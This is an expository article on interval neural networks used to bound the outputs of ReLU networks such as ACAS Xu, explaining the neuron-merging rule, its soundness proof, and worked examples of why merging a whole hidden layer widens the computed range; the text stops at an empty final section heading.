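# Interval neural networks for output range analysis: why merging all neurons of a hidden layer loses precision

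## Output ranges and networks with interval weights

An interval neural network (INN) is a neural network whose weights and biases are intervals, such as [2, 5], instead of single numbers. *Abstraction based Output Range Analysis for Neural Networks* (Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal, 2020) uses a small INN to stand in for a large network, built by merging the large network's neurons and widening the weights to account for the merging. A solver can then bound the small network's outputs with less computation, and the bounds also hold for the large network. Researchers had earlier trained networks with interval weights to represent uncertainty by predicting a range instead of a single value.

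### Feed-forward networks and their output range

A feed-forward network computes its outputs layer by layer, and the layers between the inputs and the outputs are called hidden layers. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a bias and applies an activation function to the result. In *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026), a layer with weight matrix A, bias vector b and activation function f maps the vector x to f(Ax + b), and the network is the composition of its layers. The usual activation function in this field is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU neuron is active when its weighted sum plus bias is positive and inactive when it is negative.

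Bollig gives a small network that computes the larger of two numbers. It has three hidden neurons, no biases, and an output neuron without ReLU:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂), h₃ = ReLU(−x₂)

y = h₁ + h₂ − h₃

The difference h₂ − h₃ equals x₂ whatever the sign of x₂, so y = max(x₁ − x₂, 0) + x₂ = max(x₁, x₂).

The output range of a network over a set of inputs consists of the lowest and highest values that each output can take on those inputs. If both inputs of Bollig's network vary between 0 and 1, its output range is [0, 1]. Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal define output range analysis slightly more loosely, as the problem of finding two numbers that bound the value of each output neuron for a given network and set of inputs. These bounds need not be the closest possible, so a range from minus a million to a million would often be a valid answer. An analysis is sound if its computed range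 contains every output the network can produce on the given inputs. Its precision is how close a sound range comes to the true one.

Many safety requirements are bounds on a network's output. For example, if the output of Bollig's network must never exceed 1.5, a sound range of [0, 1.4] proves that the requirement holds for every input in the set, including untested ones, even though the range is wider than the true one. A sound range of [0, 2] doesn't settle the question, because the values above 1.5 may come from a real input or only from a loose analysis. Excess width can therefore make a safe network fail the check, but it can never make an unsafe one pass. If the network steers a vehicle, its output range is also used to calculate all the states the vehicle can reach, and any excess width carries over into that calculation.

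### The ACAS Xu networks

Most of the experiments with merged networks use ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. According to *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), its developers first stored the system's advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, a worrying size for certified avionics hardware, and then explored an array of 45 prototype networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. Each network has five inputs: the distance to the intruding aircraft, the angle to it, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The five outputs are scores for clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score. Each network has 6 hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons.

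Engineers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues point out that no number of simulations can rule out a fault in the continuous space between them. One of the properties they set out to prove is an output bound. If the intruder is far away and much slower than the aircraft, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed threshold. Their solver, Reluplex, proved this for 41 of the 45 networks and ran out of time on the other four. The 41 proofs took about 110 hours in total (394,517 seconds).

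### Why exact ranges are expensive

ReLU makes the computation slow. Once the set of active hidden neurons is fixed, the network is a linear function, and linear programming finds its extreme values quickly. But 300 neurons allow up to 2³⁰⁰ such sets, roughly 10⁹⁰, and in the worst case a solver that splits each ReLU into two cases has to check them all. Reluplex avoids most of this work, but it still needed about 1.5 million case splits and days of computing for the property above.

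No algorithm is likely to be fast on every network. Katz and colleagues stated that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, which would make it as hard as any in a large class of problems for which nobody knows an algorithm that is fast on every input. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) found and repaired flaws in the proof, and showed that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

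Computing the exact upper end of a network's output range is NP-hard. The proof turns a logical formula with n variables into a network with n inputs between 0 and 1. The network's output never exceeds n/2, and it reaches n/2 only if some assignment of true and false to the variables makes the formula true. A fast way to compute the exact upper end would therefore also quickly decide whether such a formula has a solution, which is a standard NP-hard problem.

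*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that even approximating the maximum of a ReLU network within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, a method that is fast on all networks must therefore give poor bounds on some of them. The paper also analyses an exhaustive method that lists the regions of the input space on which the network is linear. For a network with d inputs and L hidden layers of n neurons, the running time grows like n^(dL). Having few inputs reduces this time, but the method is still too slow for a network with the dimensions of ACAS Xu, where n^(dL) is 50³⁰, or about 10⁵¹.

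A problem that is hard in the worst case may still be solvable for a particular network. Gurobi, a commercial optimisation solver, did not return a result when Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal ran it on a complete ACAS Xu network. Specialised tools have since done much better, and *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) lists ACAS Xu instances that several competing tools solved. The practical reason to use a smaller replacement network is now to verify networks with well over 300 neurons. In formal verification, replacing a system with a simpler one that covers its behaviour is called abstraction. *A Literature Review on Verification and Abstraction of Neural Networks* (Kanav, Křetínský and Rieder, 2025) gives the verification of larger networks as its purpose.

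### Interval arithmetic and interval propagation

There is a much cheaper way to get a sound range, which is to compute with intervals from the start. The rules are:

[a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]

[a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c]

[a, b] · [c, d] = [min(ac, ad, bc, bd), max(ac, ad, bc, bd)]

Multiplying two intervals requires all four products of their endpoints, because a negative factor reverses the order of the endpoints. For example, [−1, 2] · [3, 4] = [−4, 8]. ReLU never decreases, so it only needs to be applied to the two endpoints, which gives ReLU([a, b]) = [max(0, a), max(0, b)].

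Interval propagation applies these rules to each neuron, layer by layer, up to the outputs. It takes about as much work as running the network a few times. On Bollig's network, with both inputs in [0, 1], the difference x₁ − x₂ lies in [−1, 1], so h₁ lies in [0, 1]. The neuron h₂ also lies in [0, 1], and h₃ is always 0. Interval propagation therefore gives the output the range [0, 1] + [0, 1] − [0, 0] = [0, 2].

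The true range is [0, 1], so the result is sound but twice as wide. An output of 2 would require h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 1 at the same time, but h₁ can be 1 only if x₂ = 0, and h₂ only if x₂ = 1.

Subtracting a number from itself is the simplest example of the same fault. For x in [0, 1], x − x is always 0, but the subtraction rule gives [0, 1] − [0, 1] = [−1, 1]. The rule uses only the end points, which are the same whether the two intervals stand for one number or for two unrelated ones. The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) explains that interval arithmetic usually produces very loose bounds because it does not track the dependencies among hidden neurons. Such dependencies are almost everywhere in a deep network, since all the neurons of a layer are computed from the same values in the layer before.

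Two remedies are common. One is to split the input set into pieces and take the union of the results, as *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018) does. For x − x, the halves [0, 0.5] and [0.5, 1] each give [−0.5, 0.5], so the excess drops by half. The other is to keep a linear formula in the inputs for as long as possible, so that x − x cancels before any numbers are substituted. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) reports that such formulas cut the error of the output bounds by 85.67% compared with plain interval arithmetic.

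### An interval neural network and its two readings

In an INN, the weights and biases are intervals, as well as the values. Each connection has a lowest and a highest weight, and each neuron has a lowest and a highest bias. An ordinary network is the special case in which the lowest and highest weights of each connection are equal, as are the lowest and highest biases of each neuron.

An INN has a set of outputs for each input vector. Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal define this set layer by layer. They compute a neuron's value by choosing a number from each incoming weight interval and from the bias interval, forming the weighted sum, and applying ReLU. The output set contains every result that some series of choices can produce. They also apply ReLU in the output layer, so their outputs are never negative. In *Abstract Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2020) first pick one number from every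 interval, which yields an ordinary network called an instance of the INN. The output set for an input v consists of the outputs of all instances on v. For the same activation function, both definitions give the same set because a feed-forward computation uses each weight only once.

Sotoudeh and Thakur illustrate this with an INN that has two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output:

h₁ = ReLU([−1, 1] · v₁ + [0, 2] · v₂)

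h₂ = ReLU([−3, −2] · v₁ + [1, 2] · v₂)

y = [0, 1] · h₁ + [0, 1] · h₂

Let both inputs be 1. One instance has weights 0 and 2 into h₁, −2.5 and 1.5 into h₂, and 0.5 and 1 into y. It gives h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 0, so its output is 1. Over all instances, h₁ ranges from 0 to 3, while h₂ is always 0 because its weighted sum is at most −2 + 2 = 0. The output set is [0, 3].

An INN can stand in for an ordinary network exactly when, for every input, the INN's output set contains the network's output. This means that for each input, some instance of the INN gives the same output as the original network, though the instance may differ from one input to another.

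Interval propagation is another way to interpret the same INN. It treats the weights as intervals, applies the arithmetic rules layer by layer, and produces a separate interval for each output. In the example above it also gives [0, 3]. The two interpretations give different results when a single uncertain value reaches the output by two routes. An example is an INN with the input x = 1, a first hidden neuron h = ReLU([0, 1] · x), two further neurons a = ReLU(h) and b = ReLU(h), and the output y = a − b, without ReLU. Every instance fixes one value of h, so a and b are equal and y is 0. Interval propagation gives a and b the range [0, 1] each and y the range [−1, 1]. This is the same loss of precision as in x − x, but here the uncertainty comes from a weight.

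The two readings can give each output the same range but still differ in which outputs can occur together. Another INN of Sotoudeh and Thakur has one hidden neuron h = ReLU([−1, 1] · x) and three outputs, again without ReLU: y₁ = 2h, y₂ = [0, 2] · h and y₃ = [0, 2] · h. For x = 1, each output ranges over [0, 2] under both readings. Interval propagation therefore allows every combination of three numbers from [0, 2], including (0, 2, 2). No instance produces that combination, because if y₁ = 0, then h = 0 and the other two outputs are also 0. This difference does not affect a bound on one output, but it can affect the answer to a question such as which of the five ACAS Xu scores is the lowest.

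Interval propagation computes intervals that contain the outputs of all instances, but these intervals may also contain many values that no instance produces. The original network's output can be one of those values. A merged network may therefore be sound under interval propagation but unsound as a set of instances, which does happen with some activation functions other than ReLU.

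## How neurons are merged into an interval neural network

Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal presented their merging rule at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2019. The rule takes only a few lines of arithmetic, but its soundness is harder to prove because the original and merged networks have different numbers of hidden neurons, so the neurons' values can't be matched one to one.

### The merging rule

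The first step is to choose a partition, which divides the neurons of each hidden layer into groups. A group can contain anything from one neuron to the whole layer, and its neurons don't need to be similar. Each input and output neuron stays in its own group, so the merged network has the same inputs and outputs as the original.

Each group then becomes one neuron. Its bias is the hull of the biases in the group, so biases of −1, 0.5 and 2 give [−1, 2]. The weight from a group G to a group H in the next layer takes two operations. First, take the hull of all the original weights that lead from a neuron in G to a neuron in H. Then multiply both ends by the number of neurons in G, written |G|. If w(s, t) is the original weight from neuron s to neuron t, and b(t) is the bias of t, the formulas are:

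Ŵ(G, H) = [ |G| · min w(s, t), |G| · max w(s, t) ]

b̂(H) = [ min b(t), max b(t) ]

Here s runs over the neurons of G and t over those of H. The size of the receiving group H does not appear in either formula. The rule also works on a network that is already an INN, with the minimum taken over the lower ends of the intervals and the maximum over the upper ends.

Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal give an example with two source neurons and two receiving neurons. The weights into the first receiving neuron are 7 and 10, and those into the second are 8 and 11. Merging only the sources gives a weight of 2 · [7, 10] = [14, 20] to the first receiving neuron and 2 · [8, 11] = [16, 22] to the second. Merging the receiving neurons as well gives the hull of these intervals, [14, 22]. The formula gives the same result directly, since the four weights range from 7 to 11 and the source group has two neurons,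 so the merged weight is 2 · [7, 11] = [14, 22].

Sotoudeh and Thakur derive the same intervals from a more general definition. They consider every way of replacing the neurons in each group with a weighted average, scale the resulting smaller weight matrices by group size, and take the hull of them all. There are infinitely many such matrices, but they prove that intervals require only the finitely many that pick a single original neuron from each group. In the example, these picks give 7, 10, 8 and 11, which double to 14, 20, 16 and 22, so the hull is again [14, 22].

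Merging reduces the number of weights most between two hidden layers. Two neighbouring hidden layers of an ACAS Xu network have 50 · 50 = 2,500 weights between them. If each layer is split into five groups of ten neurons, 25 weight intervals remain. If each neuron is its own group, merging changes nothing, because every hull contains a single number and every factor is 1.

Bollig's network for the larger of two numbers, y = h₁ + h₂ − h₃ with h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂) and h₃ = ReLU(−x₂), is small enough to merge by hand. Suppose that h₁ and h₂ form one group and h₃ stays alone. The weights from x₁ into the group are 1 and 0, and those from x₂ are −1 and 1. Both neurons have an outgoing weight of 1, which the group size doubles. With m for the merged neuron, the merged network is:

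m = ReLU([0, 1] · x₁ + [−1, 1] · x₂), h₃ = ReLU(−x₂)

y = 2m − h₃

For the inputs 0.8 and 0.2, the original network has h₁ = 0.6, h₂ = 0.2 and h₃ = 0, so its output is 0.8. The instance with weights 0.5 and 0 into m gives m = 0.4 and the same output, 2 · 0.4 = 0.8. Other instances give outputs anywhere from 0 to 2 for the same inputs.

### Why the group size multiplies the weights

Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal use a small network to show that taking only the hull of the weights, without the factor, is unsound. An input neuron leads to two hidden neurons, which both lead to one output neuron, and all the weights are 1. For the input 1, both hidden neurons have the value 1, so the output is 2. Merging the two hidden neurons with plain hulls makes every weight interval [1, 1]. The merged neuron then has the value 1, so the output is 1 instead of 2.

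The merged network's only possible output is therefore 1, which excludes the true output of 2. A solver run on this network would give a false proof that the output never exceeds 1 for this input. The error grows with the group size. With 50 such hidden neurons, the true output is 50, but the network with plain hulls still outputs 1. Multiplying the outgoing weight by the group size corrects both cases.

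The merged neuron's value can be read as the average of the values in its group. The factor n, the number of neurons in the group, turns this average into the sum that the next layer uses. If all the outgoing weights equal w, the group contributes exactly n · w times its average to the next neuron. If the weights differ, the contribution also depends on which neurons have the large values, so an interval of weights has to cover all the possibilities.

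This reading also explains why the biases have no factor. Suppose two hidden neurons ignore the input, and each has a bias of 1 and an outgoing weight of 1. Both have the value 1, so the output is 2. A merged neuron with a bias of 1 and an outgoing weight of 2 gives the same output. If the bias were doubled too, the output would be 4, and the merged network would again be unsound. The weight formula omits the size of the receiving group for the same reason, since the merged receiving neuron has to reach an average of the group's values, which is no larger than the largest of them.

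In ReLU networks, multiplying the incoming weights and the bias by n, instead of the outgoing weights, produces the same outputs because n · ReLU(z) = ReLU(n · z) for every positive n. The merged neuron would then represent the sum of its group.

### The proof that the merged network is sound

The soundness theorem of Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal holds for every partition that leaves the inputs and outputs unmerged. For each input, the merged network's output set contains every output the original network can produce. The computed range is therefore sound even if a poor choice of groups makes it wide.

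Sotoudeh and Thakur later gave a version of the proof that is easier to follow because it tracks only averages. For a fixed input, they need to pick a number from every weight and bias interval of the merged network so that each merged neuron's value equals the average value of its group in the original network.

Consider first the neurons that send values forward. A group of n neurons has the values v₁, …, vₙ with average v̄, and the weights w₁, …, wₙ lead from them to one neuron of the next layer. Their joint contribution to that neuron is w₁v₁ + … + wₙvₙ. Let w_min be the smallest of these weights and w_max the largest. None of the values is negative, because ReLU produced them. Replacing every weight by w_min can therefore only lower the contribution, and replacing every weight by w_max can only raise it:

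n · w_min · v̄ ≤ w₁v₁ + … + wₙvₙ ≤ n · w_max · v̄

If v̄ is positive, dividing the contribution by v̄ gives a number between n · w_min and n · w_max. The merged weight interval contains that number, so an instance can use it as its weight. If v̄ is zero, all the values are zero, so the contribution is zero and any weight works.

In the example with weights 7 and 10, suppose the two source neurons have values 1 and 3. Their contribution is 7 · 1 + 10 · 3 = 37 and their average is 2, so the required weight is 37 / 2 = 18.5, which lies in [14, 20]. In their proof, Sotoudeh and Thakur construct this weight by taking the average of the original weights, weighted by the neurons' values, and multiplying it by the group size. In the example, this gives 2 · (¼ · 7 + ¾ · 10) = 18.5.

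The inequality is the step that requires non-negative values. For example, with the values 2 and −1 and the weights 1 and 0, the contribution is 2 and the average is 0.5. The merged weight would have to be 4, but its interval is 2 · [0, 1] = [0, 2]. Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal state this step for arbitrary real numbers, which is too general, and their proof divides by the average without treating an average of zero separately. Neither slip invalidates the theorem, because the merged values are all non-negative ReLU outputs and the inputs, which may be negative, are never merged. Soundness fails for some activation functions that produce values of both signs.

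The next step is to merge the neurons that receive these values. By the previous step, the merged sources can supply each neuron in a receiving group with its correct total (its weighted sum plus its bias). But each neuron needs its own weights for this, and the merged neuron that replaces the group has only one set. The merged neuron's value has to be the average of the group's values after ReLU.

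Let z_low be the smallest total in the receiving group and z_high the largest. The average of the values after ReLU lies between ReLU(z_low) and ReLU(z_high). ReLU has no jumps, so there is some total z between z_low and z_high for which ReLU(z) is exactly this average. Any such z is a mixture of the two extremes:

z = α · z_low + (1 − α) · z_high, with α between 0 and 1

We mix the weights and biases of the two extreme neurons in the same proportion. Each mixed weight lies between two numbers in the merged weight interval, so it is in that interval too. Likewise, the mixed bias is in the merged bias interval. With these weights and this bias, the merged neuron has the total z, and its value is the average of its group.

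The network for the larger of two numbers shows why α must be chosen carefully. For the inputs 0.2 and 0.8, the totals of h₁ and h₂ are −0.6 and 0.8. After ReLU, their values are 0 and 0.8, which average 0.4. Mixing the two neurons equally would give a total of 0.1, which is too low because the total of h₁ is negative. Mixing 2/7 of h₁ with 5/7 of h₂ gives the required 0.4. The mixed weights are 2/7 from x₁ and −2/7 + 5/7 = 3/7 from x₂, both inside their intervals [0, 1] and [−1, 1]. The output is 2 · 0.4 = 0.8, the larger of the two inputs.

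Each input neuron is a group of one, so its value is already the group's average. If the merged neurons in one layer equal the averages of their groups, the two steps above give weights and biases that make this true in the next layer. Each layer has its own weights, so the choices at one layer do not restrict those at the next. Each output neuron is also a group of one, so the chosen weights and biases define an instance of the merged network that gives the same output as the original on this input.

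Another input may need other choices, as in this network from Sotoudeh and Thakur:

h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(−x)

y₁ = h₁ + h₂, y₂ = h₁, y₃ = h₂

Merging the two hidden neurons gives the three-output INN from the previous section, with incoming weight [−1, 1] and outgoing weights 2, [0, 2] and [0, 2]. For x = 1, the original outputs are (1, 1, 0). The hidden values are 1 and 0, so the merged neuron's value h must be 0.5, and an instance with incoming weight 0.5 and outgoing weights 2, 2 and 0 reproduces the outputs. For x = −1, the outputs are (1, 0, 1), and an instance with incoming weight −0.5 and outgoing weights 2, 0 and 2 reproduces them. No single instance works for both inputs, because h must be positive each time, which requires a positive incoming weight for x = 1 and a negative one for x = −1.

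The original proof by Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal shows a stronger result. The merged network can produce not only the group averages but every combination in which each merged neuron has a value between the smallest and the largest of its group. Suppose a layer has the values 5, 6, 11, 2 and 1, with the first and third neurons in one group and the other three in another. The averages are 8 and 3, but the merged network can produce any pair with the first value in [5, 11] and the second in [1, 6].

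Soundness requires only the averages, and the other combinations reduce precision. If the neurons with the values 5 and 11 both have an outgoing weight of 1, their true contribution to the next layer is 16. In the merged network, the outgoing weight is exactly 2, but the contribution can be anything from 2 · 5 = 10 to 2 · 11 = 22.

### Merging in several steps

The merging rule also applies to INNs, so a merged network can be merged again. The result is still sound because the theorem covers each step, but it may differ from the network obtained by merging the neurons into the same final groups in one step.

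Merging neurons all at once can give a different weight from merging them in steps. If three neurons each have an outgoing weight of 1 to the same output neuron, merging all three at once gives the weight 3 · [1, 1] = [3, 3]. Merging the first two gives 2 · [1, 1] = [2, 2]. Merging the resulting neuron with the third, whose weight is 1, then gives 2 · [1, 2] = [2, 4], where [1, 2] is the hull of the two weights. The hull is multiplied by two because the merged neuron is counted as one neuron, although it already represents two.

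The interval [2, 4] is as narrow as possible for this merged neuron. After two steps, its value is the average of the third neuron's value and the average of the first two. If only the third neuron is active, with the value 1, the merged value is 0.5, so the weight must be 2 to recover the sum of 1. If only the first is active, with the value 1, its value is halved twice, to 0.25, so the weight must be 4. A plain average of all three neurons would be one third in both cases, and a weight of 3 would always be correct.

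Merging one neuron at a time makes this much worse. A fourth neuron with weight 1 turns [2, 4] into 2 · [1, 4] = [2, 8], and each further neuron doubles the upper end. For a layer of 50 such neurons, the size of an ACAS Xu hidden layer, the final interval is [2, 2⁴⁹], or about [2, 5.6 × 10¹⁴]. Merging the same 50 neurons in one step gives [50, 50].

This affects only the outgoing weights. Incoming weights and biases are combined over the receiving group by taking a plain hull, and the hull of several hulls is the same in any order. Merging groups of equal size is also harmless. For example, four neurons with outgoing weight 1, merged first into two pairs and then into one neuron, get 2 · [2, 2] = [4, 4], the same as in a single step.

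Refinement methods work through a series of merged networks. They start with a coarse partition, and if the output range is too wide to prove the requirement, they split some groups and try again. This is awkward if the network for a given partition also depends on the steps that led to it. Building each merged network directly from the original avoids the problem.

### Storing the group size on the neuron

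The dependence on the order of merging disappears if each neuron stores, alongside its bias, the number of original neurons it represents. Lal and Prabhakar introduced this version, the annotated INN, in 2023 in *Abstraction-based Safety Analysis of Linear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers*. In an ordinary network the number is 1 for every neuron, and a merged neuron gets the sum of the numbers in its group.

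The weights between merged neurons are now plain hulls, without any factor. The multiplication happens when the network runs: each value is multiplied by the number stored on its neuron before it enters the weighted sum. If L(s) is the number stored on neuron s, v(s) its value, and w(s, t) and b(t) are numbers chosen from the weight and bias intervals, the next neuron t has the value

v(t) = ReLU( Σ w(s, t) · L(s) · v(s) + b(t) )

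where the sum runs over all the neurons s of the previous layer.

Merging the three neurons in two steps now gives the right answer. After the first step, the merged neuron has the number 2 and the weight [1, 1]. After the second, it has the number 2 + 1 = 3, and its weight is still [1, 1], the hull of [1, 1] and [1, 1]. The next layer therefore receives exactly 3 times its value. The order of merging affects neither the sum of the group sizes nor the final hull, so each partition has exactly one annotated network.

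The averages in the soundness proof must change to match. Lal and Prabhakar define the value of a merged neuron as an average weighted by each neuron's stored number. When the merged pair joins the third neuron, the pair's average counts twice and the third neuron's value once, which gives the plain average of all three. The earlier argument then works with L(s) · v(s) in place of v(s), but it still requires these products to be non-negative. Lal and Prabhakar state their result for any continuous activation function, which is too broad, because storing the group size does not fix the failure for values of mixed sign.

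The annotation does not change the outputs of a network merged in a single step, because multiplying a value by n and then by a weight from [w_min, w_max] gives the same results as multiplying it by a weight from [n · w_min, n · w_max]. Annotated INNs are therefore no more precise than those of 2019 when both are built directly from the original network. Their advantage is in refinement, where many routes can lead to the same partition. Lal and Prabhakar's experiments on ACAS Xu used three partitions of this kind, with groups of eight neurons, then four, then two. In an August 2026 talk, *Abstractions for Scalable Verification of AI-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Prabhakar (2026) described refinement algorithms that search for a small merged network that is still precise enough to prove a system safe.

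## Why merging a whole hidden layer widens the range

Every partition gives a sound range, even the coarsest one, which merges each hidden layer into a single group. But the coarsest partition's range is often too wide to prove anything. A network with one input and four hidden neurons shows why, and is small enough to calculate every range by hand.

### A network with four hidden neurons

The input x varies between 0 and 1. There are no biases, and the output neuron has no ReLU:

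h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(1.1x), h₃ = ReLU(3x), h₄ = ReLU(3.2x)

y = h₁ + 1.2h₂ − h₃ − 0.9h₄

Since x is never negative, ReLU changes nothing here. The neurons h₁ and h₂ add x + 1.32x = 2.32x to the output, while h₃ and h₄ subtract 3x + 2.88x = 5.88x. The output is therefore −3.56x, and the true output range is [−3.56, 0].

Merging all four neurons gives an incoming weight of [1, 3.2]. The outgoing weights run from −1 to 1.2, and the group size multiplies both ends by four:

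m = ReLU([1, 3.2] · x)

y = [−4, 4.8] · m

The merged neuron can reach 3.2, so the output can be anything from −4 · 3.2 = −12.8 to 4.8 · 3.2 = 15.36.

Now merge h₁ with h₂ and h₃ with h₄ instead. The neuron p replaces the first pair and q the second:

p = ReLU([1, 1.1] · x), q = ReLU([3, 3.2] · x)

y = [2, 2.4] · p + [−2, −1.8] · q

For a given x, the first term lies between 2x and 2.64x, and the second between −6.4x and −5.4x. Their sum lies between −4.4x and −2.76x, so the output range is [−4.4, 0]. The table compares this range with those from the other ways of bounding the same network.

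| Method | Output range | Width | Width relative to the true range |
|---|---|---|---|
| True range | [−3.56, 0] | 3.56 | 1 |
| Groups {h₁, h₂} and {h₃, h₄} | [−4.4, 0] | 4.4 | 1.2 |
| Interval propagation, nothing merged | [−5.88, 2.32] | 8.2 | 2.3 |
| Groups {h₁, h₃} and {h₂, h₄} | [−11.76, 13.68] | 25.44 | 7.1 |
| All four neurons in one group | [−12.8, 15.36] | 28.16 | 7.9 |

The ranges for the merged networks are exact, meaning that they contain only outputs that some instance produces. If a safety requirement is that the output must never be positive, it can be proved using the network with groups {h₁, h₂} and {h₃, h₄}, but not by interval propagation on the original four neurons. A good merge with an exact solver can therefore give a tighter range than interval propagation on the full network. Merging the whole layer gives a much wider range than interval propagation, which also takes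 far less computation than a solver.

### Outgoing weights and group size

The soundness proof only needs the merged neuron to reach the average value of its group. Suppose for now that it can take no other value. If a group of n neurons has the average v, and its weights to some neuron in the next layer run from w_min to w_max, then the interval of possible contributions to that neuron has the width

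n · v · (w_max − w_min).

In the original network, the contribution for a given input is a single number, so all of this width is excess.

A larger group magnifies existing differences between the outgoing weights, but if those weights are all equal, the width is zero regardless of group size. *Abstraction and Refinement* (2022) describes the same effect for a related merging rule, which replaces two weights with the larger one, and notes that the error can be considerable if the two weights are far apart.

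In the four-neuron network, the hidden values at x = 1 are 1, 1.1, 3 and 3.2, which average 2.075. The outgoing weights differ by up to 2.2, so merging all four neurons gives a width of 4 · 2.075 · 2.2 = 18.26, even with the merged value fixed at the average. The same formula gives 0.42 + 0.62 = 1.04 for the groups {h₁, h₂} and {h₃, h₄}, and 8 + 9.03 = 17.03 for {h₁, h₃} and {h₂, h₄}. Both pairings have two groups of two, so the number of neurons can't explain the difference. The second pairing puts a positive and a negative weight in each group.

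Merging the whole layer makes n as large as possible and makes the hull cover every outgoing weight in the layer. No other partition can give a wider range. Under the annotated version of the merging rule, the order of the merges does not affect the network a partition produces, so merging the groups of any partition further gives the same network as merging the whole layer at once. Each merge is sound, so the final range contains all the earlier ones.

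### Incoming weights

The merged neuron's incoming weights are also intervals, so its value m can differ from the average. In the four-neuron network at x = 1, m can be anything from 1 to 3.2. The outgoing interval [−4, 4.8] contains both signs, so the largest value of m produces both the lowest and the highest output. Letting m vary therefore raises the width of the output range from 18.26 to 28.16.

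If the outgoing weights are all positive, the two sources of error separate neatly. Let v_low and v_high be the lowest and highest values of the merged neuron for a given input. The width of its contribution is

n · v_high · (w_max − w_min) + n · w_min · (v_high − v_low).

Differences between outgoing weights cause the first term, and uncertainty about the merged neuron's value causes the second. For the group {h₁, h₂} at x = 1, the terms are 2 · 1.1 · 0.2 = 0.44 and 2 · 1 · 0.1 = 0.20. The second term remains even if all outgoing weights are equal.

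With several inputs, the merged neuron's value can exceed that of every neuron in its group. For example, the hidden neurons ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(x₂) both have the value 1 when both inputs equal 1. The merged neuron has an incoming weight of [0, 1] from each input, so its value can reach 2. This happens because the merged neuron can combine the largest weights of different neurons, even though neither original neuron has a weight of 1 from both inputs.

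The hull of the biases adds to the error, and so can neurons that play no part in the output. Consider h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(x − 5), with outgoing weights 1 and 10, and x between 0 and 1. The neuron h₂ is inactive for all these inputs, so the true range is [0, 1]. Merging the two gives

m = ReLU(x + [−5, 0])

y = [2, 20] · m

and the upper end rises to 20. The merging rule uses only weights and biases, and the merged network has to be sound for every possible input, including x = 6, where h₂ is active. A method that looks at the input set first could simply delete h₂.

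### Positive and negative weights

In the original four-neuron network, 2.32x and −5.88x partly cancel. Grouping the neurons as {h₁, h₂} and {h₃, h₄} puts all the positive terms in p and all the negative terms in q. An exact solver uses the same x for both, so it still finds that p adds at most 2.64x while q subtracts at least 5.4x. The terms still partly cancel because the positive and negative ones are in separate groups.

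If a group contains neurons with both positive and negative outgoing weights, their contributions can't cancel, because the group has only one value and one outgoing interval. The upper end of 15.36 is the output of four neurons that all have the value 3.2 and the weight 1.2, although no neuron in the original network has both. The lower end of −12.8 likewise comes from giving all four neurons the value 3.2 and the weight −1.

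Interval propagation on the unmerged network loses cancellation in another way. It keeps all four weights but treats the four hidden values as unrelated, so it can set h₁ and h₂ to their maximum while h₃ and h₄ are zero. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, give an exact formula for this loss in linear networks, which have no activation functions. The true width depends on the absolute value of the product of the weight matrices, whereas interval propagation takes the absolute value of every weight before multiplying.

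The four-neuron network is linear on [0, 1], so the formula applies to it. The products of incoming and outgoing weights are 1, 1.32, −3 and −2.88. They sum to −3.56, so the true width is 3.56, but interval propagation gives a width of 8.2, the sum of their absolute values. Mao and colleagues prove that for linear networks with two weight matrices, interval propagation is exact only if, for each input-output pair, no two of these products have opposite signs.

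Interval propagation on the merged network combines both kinds of loss. For the groups {h₁, h₂} and {h₃, h₄}, it gives [−6.4, 2.64], slightly wider than the [−5.88, 2.32] it gives without merging. Merging never narrows the range that interval propagation gives for a ReLU network, because merging replaces each value and weight with an interval that contains it. The advantage in the table depends on a solver that tracks x.

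### One number for a whole layer

A layer of 50 neurons passes 50 numbers to the next layer. After a whole-layer merge, only one number is left, and very different inputs can produce the same one. A small example is

h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(1 − x)

y = h₁ − h₂

with x between 0 and 1. The output is 2x − 1, which rises from −1 to 1. But h₁ and h₂ always add up to 1, so their average is 0.5 for every x.

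Even if the merged neuron always had exactly this average, its value would contain no information about x. Its outgoing interval is 2 · [−1, 1] = [−2, 2], so the output could be anything in [−1, 1] for every input. This is the true range, but the merged network no longer captures how y depends on x. It could not prove, for example, that y is positive whenever x is above 0.5. If y were a value inside a larger network, no later layer could recover this dependence.

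The actual merging rule also widens the range of the merged neuron's value. Its incoming weight is [−1, 1] and its bias is [0, 1], so it can reach 2 when x = 1. The output range becomes [−4, 4], four times as wide as the true one.

If every hidden layer is merged into a single neuron, the network becomes a chain. Each hidden value then goes to only one neuron until the output layer, so there are no dependencies between neurons for a solver to use. When each input has its own interval, interval propagation already gives the exact range of each output of the chain, so a solver that uses more computation can't narrow it. Since merging never makes interval propagation more precise, this range is at least as wide as the one interval propagation gives on the original network.

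### How the error grows with depth

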